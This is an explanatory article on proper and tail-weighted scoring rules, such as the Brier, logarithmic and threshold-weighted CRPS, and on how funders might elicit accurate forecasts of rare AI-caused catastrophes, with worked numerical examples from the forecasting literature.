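# Tail-weighted scoring rules and subsidised markets for forecasting rare AI catastrophes

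## Why ordinary scoring gives little reward for accuracy on rare events

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the outcome into a number. Meteorologists use scoring rules to check weather forecasts, forecasting websites to rank their members, and economists to get people to state what they believe. A tail-weighted scoring rule gives extra weight to extreme outcomes. In a subsidised prediction market, a sponsor commits to lose money to traders, so that anyone who moves the price towards the right probability can expect a profit. Either method might produce better probabilities for unlikely, very harmful events, including catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI).

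How much a funder should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe depends heavily on whether its chance is 1% or 0.1%, and the funder can pay forecasters to find out. Published estimates are compatible with either figure, and with much higher ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives an expert estimate of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 for an AI-related catastrophe. It also cites a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which it attributes to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

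The funder can ask a yes/no question, which is answered with a single probability, or ask for a severity forecast, which is a distribution over how large a harm will be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, a panel estimated the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. A severity forecast suits a quantity such as financial losses from cybercrime, which the institute also asked its panel about. A ladder of yes/no questions at rising thresholds approximates a severity forecast. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of weekly forecasts by AI models, makes such ladders easy to produce, because models can answer at many thresholds without tiring.

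### Proper and strictly proper rules

A forecaster whom the funder pays by formula may expect to earn more by stating a probability she doesn't believe. A scoring rule is proper if stating her true belief gives her the best expected score, and strictly proper if anything else gives a worse one. Write S(p, q) for the score that a forecaster with belief q expects from stating p. If lower scores are better, as in Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a rule is proper when S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper when the two sides are equal only at p = q. If the score is a payment, higher is better and the inequality is reversed.

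If a forecaster's score is proportional to the probability she gave to whatever happened, she does best by understating rare risks. Suppose she believes a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance and states p. Her expected score is proportional to 0.001p + 0.999(1 − p), which grows as p shrinks, so she does best by stating zero. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that the same linear rule also fails for forecasts of a continuous quantity. Counting how often the outcome a forecaster called likelier happened is proper, but not strictly proper. Forecasts of 0.1%, 1% and 49% all earn the same score, so she can't gain by misstating her belief but has no incentive to report it precisely.

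The two most common strictly proper scoring rules for yes/no questions are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Lower scores are better on both. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 20% forecast of rain scores 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The same forecast scores 1.61 if it rains and 0.22 if it stays dry, while a 0% forecast gets an infinite score if it rains.

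For severity forecasts the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the harm will be at most x, and let y be the harm that occurs. Then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int \left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\right)^2 dx,$$

where the indicator is 1 if y ≤ x and 0 otherwise. At each x the squared term is the Brier score for the question of whether the harm stays within x, so the CRPS is the Brier score added up over every threshold. Suppose a forecast gives 90% to no loss and 10% to a loss of 10 billion dollars. If no loss occurs, the forecast is off by 0.1 at every threshold up to 10 billion, and the score is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 billion dollars. If the loss does occur, the score is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 billion. As Gneiting and Raftery note, the score comes in the units of the outcome, and for a forecaster who names a single figure it is just the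 absolute error.

Brier proposed his score in 1950 as one that forecasters could not game by misreporting their beliefs. I. J. Good put forward the logarithmic score in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of propriety to John McCarthy in 1956, and the CRPS followed in 1976. For yes/no questions, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

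### What a tenfold error costs

Suppose the true chance of the catastrophe is 0.1%, though in practice nobody could know this. One forecaster says 0.1% and another says 1%. A forecaster who states p when the true chance is q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is the penalty for error. For the 1% forecaster, that penalty is 0.009², or 0.000081. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), or about 0.0067 for the same forecaster.

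Now take an even chance, and compare a forecaster who says 50% with one who says 60%.

| True chance | Accurate forecast | Other forecast | Expected Brier advantage | Expected logarithmic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |

The Brier score rewards accuracy about the coin flip about 123 times as much as accuracy about the catastrophe, while the logarithmic score rewards it three times as much. Both are ordinary, strictly proper rules, yet the choice between them changes the relative reward by a factor of about 40.

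The Brier figure is defensible, since an error of 0.9 percentage points is smaller than one of ten points and for many purposes matters less. How much it matters depends on the decisions that depend on the forecast. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Mark Schervish that every proper rule for yes/no questions is equivalent to a weighted mixture of simple decisions, each with its own cut-off probability above which acting is worthwhile. The Brier score weights all cut-offs from 0 to 1 equally. Forecasts of 0.1% and 1% lead to different actions only for someone whose cut-off lies between them, which is less than a hundredth of the range, so the Brier score poorly serves a funder who would start spending at 0.5%. The logarithmic score weights a cut-off c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which gives much more weight to cut-offs near 0 and 1.

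As events become rarer, the logarithmic score's reward for accuracy shrinks more slowly than the Brier score's, but it still shrinks. When the true chance q is very small, overstating it tenfold incurs an expected penalty of about 81q² under the Brier score and about 6.7q under the logarithmic score. If the event is ten times rarer, the Brier penalty falls a hundredfold and the logarithmic penalty tenfold. The logarithmic score also penalises understatement more heavily. Forecasting 1% when the truth is 0.1% and forecasting 0.1% when the truth is 1% both incur a Brier penalty of 0.000081, but the logarithmic penalty is about 0.007 in the first case and 0.014 in the second. This favours the logarithmic score for a funder who worries more about underestimated risks than overestimated ones.

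The Brier score can favour a forecast of zero for a rare event over one that overstates its chance. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) took an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000 and showed that a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 400. He thought this was reason enough to abandon the Brier score. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) show more generally that, for any event with a chance below one half, zero beats every forecast more than twice the true chance. Rather than reject the Brier score outright, they would choose the rule to suit the task. They lean towards the logarithmic score where false confidence could lead to deaths, but warn that likelihood-based comparisons are unbounded, so a few surprising observations can swing them. The logarithmic score also gives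 an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens, and a funder could not collect that penalty.

The Brier gap looks even smaller in money. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) uses the example of a payment of 100 × (1 − Brier score). If the unit is a dollar, the accurate forecaster, who says 0.1%, can expect to earn 0.8 cents more than the one who says 1%. On the even-chance question, the accurate forecaster can expect to earn a dollar more. Multiplying a proper rule by a positive constant leaves it proper, so the funder could raise the stake to a million dollars, but the accurate forecaster's expected advantage on the catastrophe question would then be 81 dollars. Each forecaster could expect to receive nearly the full million for saying that the event is unlikely.

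The same arithmetic applies to severity forecasts, but when losses are measured in dollars, the width of the tail offsets most of the effect of squaring. Suppose two forecasters disagree, 0.1% against 1%, about whether losses will pass each threshold between 100 and 200 billion dollars, and the lower figure is right. Their expected CRPS differs by 0.000081 × 100 billion, or 8.1 million dollars. If they disagreed instead by 50% against 60% on thresholds between one and two billion, the difference would be 10 million. If losses are measured by the logarithm of dollars, the two ranges have the same width, since each is a doubling, and the second difference is again 123 times the first. Threshold-weighted versions of the CRPS let the scorer choose which thresholds count, so that the choice of unit doesn't decide it.

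### Honesty, effort and discrimination

A funder who asks for "better" probabilities may want honest reports, more research behind them, or a way to tell good forecasters from bad ones. A scoring rule can achieve one of these goals without the others, and testing whether it achieves each goal requires different evidence.

Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster maximises her expected score by reporting her true belief, whether that belief is 0.1% or 50%, and however little she would lose by misreporting it slightly. The proof assumes that she cares only about her expected score. Liu and Saona give an example of an analyst who also cares about risk. She believes a project has a 75% chance of success. Under their payment rule, reporting 75% gives her an expected payment of 81.25 but could leave her with only 43.75, whereas reporting 50% guarantees her 75. If she dislikes risk enough, she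 reports 50%. This kind of risk aversion moves reports towards 50%, so it would raise the reported probabilities of rare events.

Prizes can also undermine the incentive to report honestly that a proper scoring rule creates. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes the football prediction tournaments of the mathematics department at York. MacKay was leading the 2010 contest with a few games to go when he stopped submitting the probabilities he had calculated and gave more cautious ones to protect his lead. A forecaster in second or third place has the opposite motive, to gamble. Any reward that is not proportional to the score encourages such misreporting, so the funder needs evidence of how people behave under the actual payment terms as well as a proof that the rule is proper.

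Liu and Saona point out that a proper scoring rule may still pay too little to make research worthwhile, and that proper rules differ greatly in how much a forecaster gains from being informed. A forecaster who can earn 81 dollars by moving from 1% to 0.1% will not spend a month on the question, though she may honestly report her uninformed guess. How much research a payment can buy depends on how that gain compares with the cost of the work, and proving that a rule is proper does not settle this.

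Raising the stakes does not make it easier to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, because multiplying every score by a thousand multiplies the luck along with the skill. MacKay calculates how slowly luck averages out even on balanced questions. A forecaster who is always ten percentage points off still has about a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, and about 2% over 400. The problem is different with rare events. If 100 independent questions each have a true chance of 0.1%, there is a 90% probability that none of the events happens. In that case, both the Brier and the logarithmic score rank forecasters by how low their probabilities were, and anyone who said zero comes first.

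Serafini and colleagues tested a much larger case, comparing a correct forecast with one a third as large across 10,000 cells of an earthquake map, each with a true chance of 0.1%. They declared a winner only when the whole confidence interval for the score difference lay on one side of zero. The Brier score identified the better forecast 21% of the time and the logarithmic score 30%. Nearly all the remaining cases were inconclusive. Always predicting disaster becomes the best strategy if forecasters are judged only on the disasters that do occur to avoid the long wait, a problem described in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015).

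Most tournaments mix questions about rare events with ordinary ones, which hides skill at forecasting rare events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 on events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly and gives the base rate on the other questions averages a Brier score of 0.125. Another who gives the base rate on the rare events, but cuts the score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.1 and wins comfortably.

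More data would not necessarily settle such comparisons either. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many observations, because the rules agree only that the true probabilities rank first. In Jewson's pair, the forecast of zero would always stay ahead of the forecast of 1 in 400 on the Brier score, but would fall permanently behind on the logarithmic score the first time the event occurred.

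## Which weighted scoring rules keep forecasters honest

### Weighting the outcome

If a funder multiplies an ordinary score by 100 whenever a rare catastrophe happens, so that accuracy about it counts for more, forecasters can hedge, which means improving their expected score by reporting something they don't believe. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) raised this objection in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* to a similar method from econometrics. Amisano and Giacomini (2007) had multiplied the logarithmic score by a weight that depended on the outcome, to compare forecasts mainly in the part of the range that interested them.

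The proof is short. Let g be the probability density that the forecaster believes, S₀ a proper rule on which lower scores are better, and w(y) the weight on outcome y. Her expected weighted score for a forecast F is

$$\int w(y)\,S_0(F,y)\,g(y)\,dy \;=\; c\int S_0(F,y)\,g_w(y)\,dy,\qquad g_w(y)=\frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{c},\qquad c=\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz.$$

Her report doesn't affect c. The rest of the right-hand side is the score that someone who believed g_w would expect from the unweighted rule. Since that rule is proper, her best report is g_w, which is her true density multiplied by the weight and rescaled to integrate to one.

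If the score on a yes/no question is multiplied by k when the catastrophe happens, a forecaster who believes its chance is q does best by reporting kq/(kq + 1 − q). When k is 100 and q is 0.1%, the best report is 0.1/1.099, or 9.1%. This holds for both the Brier and the logarithmic score, because the proof requires only that the unweighted rule is proper. If the funder scores only catastrophes, the best report is 100%, however small q is.

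A funder who knows the weight can turn a report of 9.1% back into 0.1%, but this correction works only if every forecaster has distorted her belief by exactly the right amount. It would turn an honest report of 0.1% into 0.001%.

An ordinary strictly proper rule is not enough to keep forecasters honest when the event itself could stop the payments, because the chance of being paid acts as an unintended weight in the formula. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is only a one in ten chance that anyone would settle the account after a catastrophe. The catastrophe then has a weight of 0.1 for her, so if she believes its risk is 0.1%, her best report is 0.01%. If she expects no settlement at all, her best report is zero.

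### The forecaster's dilemma

People who judge forecasters only after a disaster give every other outcome a weight of zero. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors tried six scientists and a government official for not warning the public, and a court convicted them of involuntary manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Lerch and colleagues use the case, along with the fame of economists who predicted the 2008 financial crisis, to illustrate what they call the forecaster's dilemma.

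They also simulated it, drawing 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve whose centre moved from case to case. The perfect forecaster knew the centre each time. The unconditional forecaster knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes. The extremist also knew the centre but added two and a half standard deviations to it. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, same cut-off |
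|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores by far the worst on all outcomes but best on the top 5%, because most of what makes an outcome extreme in this simulation is unpredictable. Outcomes in the top 5% average about 2.06. On those occasions the perfect forecaster's centre averages 0.69 and the extremist's averages 3.19, which is closer. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes more predictable, the perfect forecaster won on the extreme cases as well, so the dilemma is worst when outcomes are hardest to predict.

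Selecting cases by forecast instead of by outcome doesn't necessarily keep forecasters honest. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that will keep its more expensive rainfall system only if it beats a cheaper one on heavy rain. If the agency scores only the hours with at least 20 mm of rain, the expensive system's developers do best by always forecasting the average they would expect given that at least 20 mm falls. If it scores the hours in which either system forecast at least 20 mm, they can forecast exactly 20 mm to bring an hour into the test whenever they expect that figure to beat the cheaper system's. If it scores only the hours in which the cheaper system forecast at least 20 mm, that system's developers can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. Lerch and colleagues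 regard grouping cases by forecast as harmless for checking calibration, but Taggart's developers can exploit the selection rule because they know it in advance.

Hedging can also happen without any intent to deceive. *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds* (Wessel, Ferro and colleagues, 2025) reports that a wind-speed model fitted to an outcome-weighted score overpredicted extreme winds.

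### Weighting the thresholds

The last column of the table uses the threshold-weighted CRPS, whose weight depends on the threshold in question and never on what happened:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int w(z)\left(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\right)^2dz.$$

As in the ordinary CRPS, the squared term at each threshold is a Brier score. A sum of proper scores with fixed, non-negative weights is also proper, so the rule is proper for every weight function w. The idea goes back to Matheson and Winkler's 1976 article on the CRPS. According to *Weighted scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software package, they remarked that an experimenter particularly interested in some values could raise the weight there. The rule is now the most widely used of its kind, according to *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025), which used it to compare an AI weather model with a conventional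 one on heavy rain.

The earlier forecast gives 90% to no loss and 10% to a loss of 10 billion dollars. Suppose the weight is one above 5 billion and zero below. If no loss occurs, the forecast is off by 0.1 at every threshold from 5 to 10 billion, so the score is 0.1² × 5 = 0.05 billion. If the loss occurs, the forecast is off by 0.9 at those thresholds, and the score is 0.9² × 5 = 4.05 billion. A forecaster who moved 30 of the 90 percentage points from no loss to a loss of 3 billion would get the same scores, because both forecasts give the same probabilities to losses above 5 billion.

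*Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) shows that an ordinary CRPS gives the same score if the scorer first raises every value below the threshold, in both the forecast and the outcome, to the threshold. In the example, the forecast becomes 90% on 5 billion and 10% on 10 billion, and an outcome of no loss becomes 5 billion. This step, called censoring, keeps the probability of staying below the threshold but discards the detail of what happens there. The calculation is easy when a forecast is a list of simulated scenarios, because the scorer only has to raise the small ones to the threshold.

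A rule that disregards everything below a threshold can't be strictly proper, because it gives the same score to forecasts that differ only there. The natural substitute is strict local propriety, which means that a forecast gets the same expected score as the true distribution only if it matches that distribution throughout the region of interest, including the region's total probability. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, proved that the threshold-weighted CRPS is strictly locally proper when the weight covers everything above a threshold. If the weight covers only a band, say losses between 10 and 100 billion, the score also depends on how the forecast divides the remaining probability between smaller and larger losses. A funder might not mind that, since it is useful to know whether a forecaster puts that probability on no loss or on a trillion-dollar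 loss.

The funder can restore strict propriety by giving every threshold some weight. Wessel and colleagues use a weight of one everywhere plus an extra amount above the tail threshold. Lerch and colleagues use a smooth curve that rises from near zero to one around the tail threshold.

Even in years without a catastrophe, the threshold-weighted CRPS also depends on how severe the forecaster predicts one would be. Suppose two forecasters both give a 1% chance to a loss above $10 billion, but the first thinks such a loss would be $20 billion and the second $1,010 billion. If the weight starts at $10 billion, a year without a loss adds a penalty of 0.01² × $10 billion, or $1 million, to the first forecaster's score and $100 million to the second's. The second forecaster can be right and still have the worse total score for decades, until the catastrophe happens and reverses the order. Propriety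 guarantees only that the true distribution scores best on average. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026) points out that a fixed threshold also isn't guaranteed to reveal how heavy the extreme tail is.

For forecasters who will give only a single expected loss, Taggart splits the squared error at a chosen point into two scores. The best report under each score is still the true expected value. If the split is at 10, a forecast of 5 followed by an outcome of 30 has a squared error of 625, of which 400 belongs to the upper part. A forecast of 12 followed by an outcome of zero has a squared error of 144, of which 44 belongs to the upper part. The upper part therefore penalises both false alarms and missed disasters, which the selective tests failed to do.

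### Conditional, censored and penalised likelihood

Because the threshold-weighted CRPS consists of Brier scores, it shares their small rewards for accuracy about small probabilities. Diks and colleagues started from the logarithmic score instead, and in 2011 proposed two weighted versions of it. Write f for the forecast density and P for the weighted probability ∫w(z)f(z)dz. If the weight is one inside the region of interest and zero outside, P is simply the forecast probability of the region. The two rules are

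$$\mathrm{CL}(f,y)=-w(y)\log\frac{f(y)}{P},\qquad \mathrm{CSL}(f,y)=-w(y)\log f(y)-(1-w(y))\log(1-P).$$

The conditional likelihood score is zero when the loss falls outside the region. When the loss falls inside, the score is the logarithmic score of the forecast's conditional distribution of losses, given that the loss is in the region. The censored likelihood score treats all losses outside the region as a single outcome and takes the ordinary logarithmic score of the resulting forecast.

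A third rule, which Pelenis proposed in 2014, is the penalised likelihood score:

$$\mathrm{PWL}(f,y)=-w(y)\log f(y)-w(y)+P.$$

Here the forecaster pays a charge equal to the probability she gives the region, whatever happens, and that charge stops her from inflating it.

Suppose the region of interest is losses above $10 billion. Forecaster A gives such a loss a probability of 0.1%, and forecaster B gives it 10%. Both think that a loss above $10 billion would have an 80% chance of staying below $100 billion.

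| Loss | Forecast of A | Forecast of B | Conditional score, A and B | Censored score, A and B | Penalised score, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 billion | 99.9% | 90% | 0 and 0 | 0.001 and 0.105 | 0.001 and 0.100 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 0.08% | 8% | 0.22 and 0.22 | 7.13 and 2.53 | 6.13 and 1.63 |
| Above 100 billion | 0.02% | 2% | 1.61 and 1.61 | 8.52 and 3.91 | 7.52 and 3.01 |

The conditional score is identical for A and B whatever happens, although they disagree a hundredfold about the chance of a disaster. The rule is proper, so neither forecaster gains by misreporting, but neither has an incentive to report that probability accurately. A funder who used it would pay for information about how bad a catastrophe would be but learn nothing reliable about how likely one is. If A is right, A's expected advantage over B is about 0.100 on the censored score and 0.094 on the penalised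 score. Holzmann and Klar place the penalised rule between the other two because it puts less weight on the region's probability than the censored rule does, but the difference is small for rare regions.

The conditional rule can't rank forecasts of a single yes/no question. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which Jim wins a car if he draws the one silver ball from a vase that also holds two orange and three blue balls. Jim guesses that the vase holds one silver, four orange and one blue, while his friend Pam guesses two silver, one orange and three blue. Pam's forecast is closer to the truth overall, and the ordinary logarithmic score favours her. But Jim cares only about the silver ball, and his forecast for it is exactly right. If the scorer lumps orange and blue together, Jim's expected score is 0.07 higher than Pam's.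 If the scorer conditions on silver, both forecasts become a certainty of silver, and both players score zero every time.

### Building a rule for any region

Two theorems by Holzmann and Klar show what conditioning loses and how to put it back. The first starts from any proper rule S. The scorer takes the forecast p, multiplies it by the weight, rescales it to get p_w, and computes

$$\hat S(p,y;w)=w(y)\,S(p_w,y).$$

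This rule corrects the tempting mistake by having the scorer make the distortion that the forecaster would otherwise have made herself. She then has no reason to distort her forecast, so the rule is proper. Applying the recipe to the logarithmic score gives the conditional likelihood. But rescaling removes the region's total probability from the score, so any forecast proportional to the true distribution there scores as well as the true distribution. Holzmann and Klar remark that the scorer must calculate the region's probability to apply the conditional rule, even though the incentives don't depend on it.

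The second theorem adds a yes/no score for whether the outcome falls in the region. If s is any strictly proper rule for a yes/no question, the added term is

$$w(y)\,s(P,1)+(1-w(y))\,s(P,0),$$

and the sum is strictly locally proper, provided that the S of the first theorem was strictly proper. Choosing the logarithmic score for s turns the conditional likelihood into the censored one, and a slightly different choice gives the penalised one. The funder may also multiply s by any positive constant, and so decide separately how much the chance of a catastrophe and its severity should count. The theorem doesn't say which s to choose. With the Brier score, the reward for saying 0.1% rather than 1% would again be 0.000081 times the constant.

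de Punder and colleagues object that adding a second score changes what the total measures, since part of it now comes from a rule that the funder didn't start with. They apply the original rule to the censored forecast instead, and prove that this keeps any strictly proper rule strictly locally proper. For the logarithmic score their construction gives the censored likelihood. For the CRPS with a one-sided weight it gives the threshold-weighted CRPS. For a band it gives a new rule that doesn't depend on how the forecast divides the probability outside.

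All the rules that divide by P are undefined if a forecast gives the region zero probability. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, therefore recommends the conditional type only when the weight is positive everywhere or the events are not rare. This rules out the conditional type for many simulations, since a forecast made of 50 scenarios may contain no catastrophe. If the catastrophe then happens, the censored likelihood is infinite, like the ordinary logarithmic score, while the threshold-weighted CRPS stays finite.

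Conditional rules also give no information about predicted severity until a catastrophe has happened. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) makes this point about the outcome-weighted CRPS, the rule the first theorem gives when S is the CRPS. Even with a yes/no score added, two forecasters who agree on the chance of crossing the threshold get the same score in every quiet year, although one may expect far worse losses beyond it. The same is true of the censored likelihood. For a funder this is partly an advantage, because the threshold-weighted CRPS gives forecasters worse scores in quiet years merely for predicting a more severe tail.

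### Weighting the quantiles

Gneiting and Ranjan also proposed a version that weights probability levels of the forecast instead of amounts of loss. The α-quantile of a forecast, F⁻¹(α), is the loss that the forecaster expects the outcome to stay below with probability α. The quantile-weighted CRPS is

$$\int_0^1 2\left(\mathbf{1}\{y<F^{-1}(\alpha)\}-\alpha\right)\left(F^{-1}(\alpha)-y\right)v(\alpha)\,d\alpha,$$

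where v(α) is the weight. If a forecaster puts her 99% quantile at 10 billion dollars and no loss occurs, the term at that level is 2 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.2 billion. If the loss is 50 billion, it is 2 × 0.99 × 40 = 79.2 billion. The rule suits a funder who cares about the worst 1% of outcomes but can't say in advance how many dollars that means.

Holzmann and Klar show that when a scoring rule puts its weight on the quantile levels above 99%, a forecast matches the expected score of the true distribution only if its quantiles are correct at all those levels. The drawback is that the range of losses scored depends on the forecast, so a forecaster whose 99% quantile is 10 billion is scored on a different range from one whose 99% quantile is a trillion. A funder with a definite threshold in mind, such as the size of loss that would bankrupt insurers, would do better to weight thresholds.

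### What remains for a single yes/no question

Many questions about AI catastrophes have no severity scale. On such a question the outcome y is 0 or 1, and a forecaster who states p has F(z) = 1 − p for every threshold z between 0 and 1. The squared term is then (p − y)² at each of those thresholds, and the integral becomes

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}=(p-y)^2\int_0^1 w(z)\,dz.$$

On a yes/no question, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the Brier score times a constant. The weight function sets only that constant, so it can raise the stakes but cannot change how the rule treats an error at 0.1% compared with one at 50%. With a series of yes/no questions at increasing thresholds, the funder can weight some questions more than others, but each one is still scored with the Brier score.

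The funder can still change the weight over probability levels, using Schervish's result that every proper rule for a yes/no question is a mixture of simple decisions. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, credit earlier versions of it to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and Savage in 1971. Each decision belongs to somebody who takes precautions if the forecast exceeds a cut-off c. Needless precautions cost c, and a disaster without precautions costs 1 − c. At a cut-off of 0.1%, the unprepared disaster is 999 times as costly as the false alarm. The score for a forecast p is the sum of these costs over all cut-offs, with a weight ω(c) on each:

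$$L(1,p)=\int_p^1(1-c)\,\omega(c)\,dc,\qquad L(0,p)=\int_0^p c\,\omega(c)\,dc.$$

L(1, p) is the score if the event happens and L(0, p) the score if it doesn't. Any non-negative weight function ω over cut-offs gives a proper rule, and the rule is strictly proper if every interval of cut-offs, however short, has some weight. The Brier score gives every cut-off a weight of 2. The logarithmic score gives a cut-off of 0.1% about 250 times the weight of one at 50%.

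The expected penalty for stating p when the true chance is q is

$$\int_q^p (c-q)\,\omega(c)\,dc,$$

so only the cut-offs between the truth and the report matter. To reward forecasters for distinguishing 0.1% from 1%, a rule must place weight in that interval. Buja and colleagues offer a convenient family of weights, ω(c) proportional to c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1), which they call the beta family after the probability distribution with the same formula. Setting both parameters to 1 gives the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives the logarithmic score. To concentrate the weight around a cut-off of interest, the scorer chooses α and β so that α/(α + β) equals that cut-off, and increases both to make the peak narrower. For a funder who would start spending at 0.5%, α = 1 and β = 199 is a simple choice.

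The table compares this rule with four others. One is boosting loss, a proper rule with α and β both equal to −1/2, which Buja and colleagues derived from a method for training classifiers. Another is the Brier score with the 100-fold weight on the catastrophe, repaired using Holzmann and Klar's first theorem. The repaired version is strictly proper because both outcomes have positive weight. The beta rule is scaled to have the same total weight as the Brier score.

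| Rule | Weight ω(c) | Expected advantage of 0.1% over 1%, truth 0.1% | Expected advantage of 50% over 60%, truth 50% | Score for forecasting zero if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 0.000081 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 0.0067 | 0.020 | infinite |
| Boosting loss | 1/(2(c(1 − c))^1.5) | 0.047 | 0.021 | infinite |
| Brier with 100-fold weight, repaired | 20,000/(1 + 99c)³ | 0.19 | 0.0005 | 100 |
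| Beta, α = 1, β = 199 | 398(1 − c)^198 | 0.0044 | almost 0 | 1.99 |

The beta rule rewards accuracy on the catastrophe 54 times as much as the Brier score does, and its worst penalty is only twice as large. But it gives practically no reward for telling 50% from 60%, so a funder couldn't sensibly use it on a mixed set of questions. The repaired rule's worst penalty is about 50 times larger, and after adjusting for that, it behaves much like the beta rule.

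The worst penalty, shown in the last column, limits how much a rule can reward better forecasts in the tail. The score for forecasting zero when the event happens is the integral of (1 − c)ω(c) over all cut-offs, so a rule with a finite worst penalty has limited weight to distribute. The most efficient way to reward a forecast of 0.1% over one of 1% is to put all the weight at a cut-off just below 1%. The expected advantage is then about 0.9% of the worst penalty, or about 9,100 dollars with a million at stake, compared with 81 dollars under the Brier score. Such a rule would no longer be strictly proper, because every forecast below the cut-off would earn the same.

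Buja and colleagues give a practical reason not to use a rule that depends on a single cut-off. People seldom know their costs precisely, so a rule that averages over a range of plausible cut-offs is more robust. They also warn that the logarithmic score puts so much weight near 0 and 1 that results depend strongly on the most extreme probabilities.

For severity forecasts, the funder can set one weight over thresholds and another over cut-offs. Lerch and colleagues describe a threshold-weighted rule that uses the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score at each threshold. When the two forecasters give probabilities of 0.1% and 1% for thresholds between 100 and 200 billion dollars, this raises the expected difference in their scores from 8.1 million to about 670 million dollars. When the forecasts are 50% and 60% for thresholds between one and two billion dollars, it raises the difference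 only from 10 million to 20 million dollars.

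## What weighted scores cannot detect

A funder who pays forecasters by a proper weighted rule gives them a reason to report their beliefs about the tail honestly, but it is harder to tell afterwards which of them understood the tail. No score can detect certain features of a tail, and detecting others would take centuries of data.

### How heavy the tail is

The tail index of a loss distribution measures how slowly the probability of a loss falls as the loss grows. If the tail follows a power law with index γ, a loss a thousand times larger is 1000^(−1/γ) times as likely. Suppose two forecasters both give a loss above $1 billion a 1% chance, but one expects a tail index of 0.5 and the other expects 1.5. The first then gives a loss above $1 trillion a chance of one in 100 million, and the second gives it one in 10,000. Extrapolating from past losses to much larger ones requires knowing which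 of them is right.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove, in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, that no scoring function can elicit the tail index. A feature of a distribution is elicitable if some scoring function gives the best expected score to its true value and no other. The mean is elicitable, through squared error, and so is any quantile. The tail index and the largest possible loss are not elicitable. Both are what Brehmer and Strokorb call max-functionals, meaning that a mixture of two distributions takes the larger of their two values, however small the share of the distribution with that value.

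Their proof is easy to follow for the largest possible loss. Suppose distribution A allows losses up to $1 billion and distribution B up to $1 trillion. If a scoring function worked, someone who believed A would expect a better score from reporting $1 billion, and someone who believed B would expect a better score from reporting $1 trillion. For someone who believes a mixture, the gap between the two expected scores is a weighted average of the gaps under A and B. It moves steadily from one sign to the other as B's share rises, so at some share it is zero and both reports have the same expected score. But the largest possible loss is $1 trillion whenever B's share is above zero, so a working scoring function would give the $1 trillion report a better expected score.

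Asking the forecaster for more numbers does not help with a max-functional. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, no finite list of elicitable numbers is enough to determine one. More numbers do help with Expected Shortfall, the average loss in, say, the worst 1% of cases, which is not elicitable alone but becomes so if the forecaster also reports the quantile at which the worst 1% begins.

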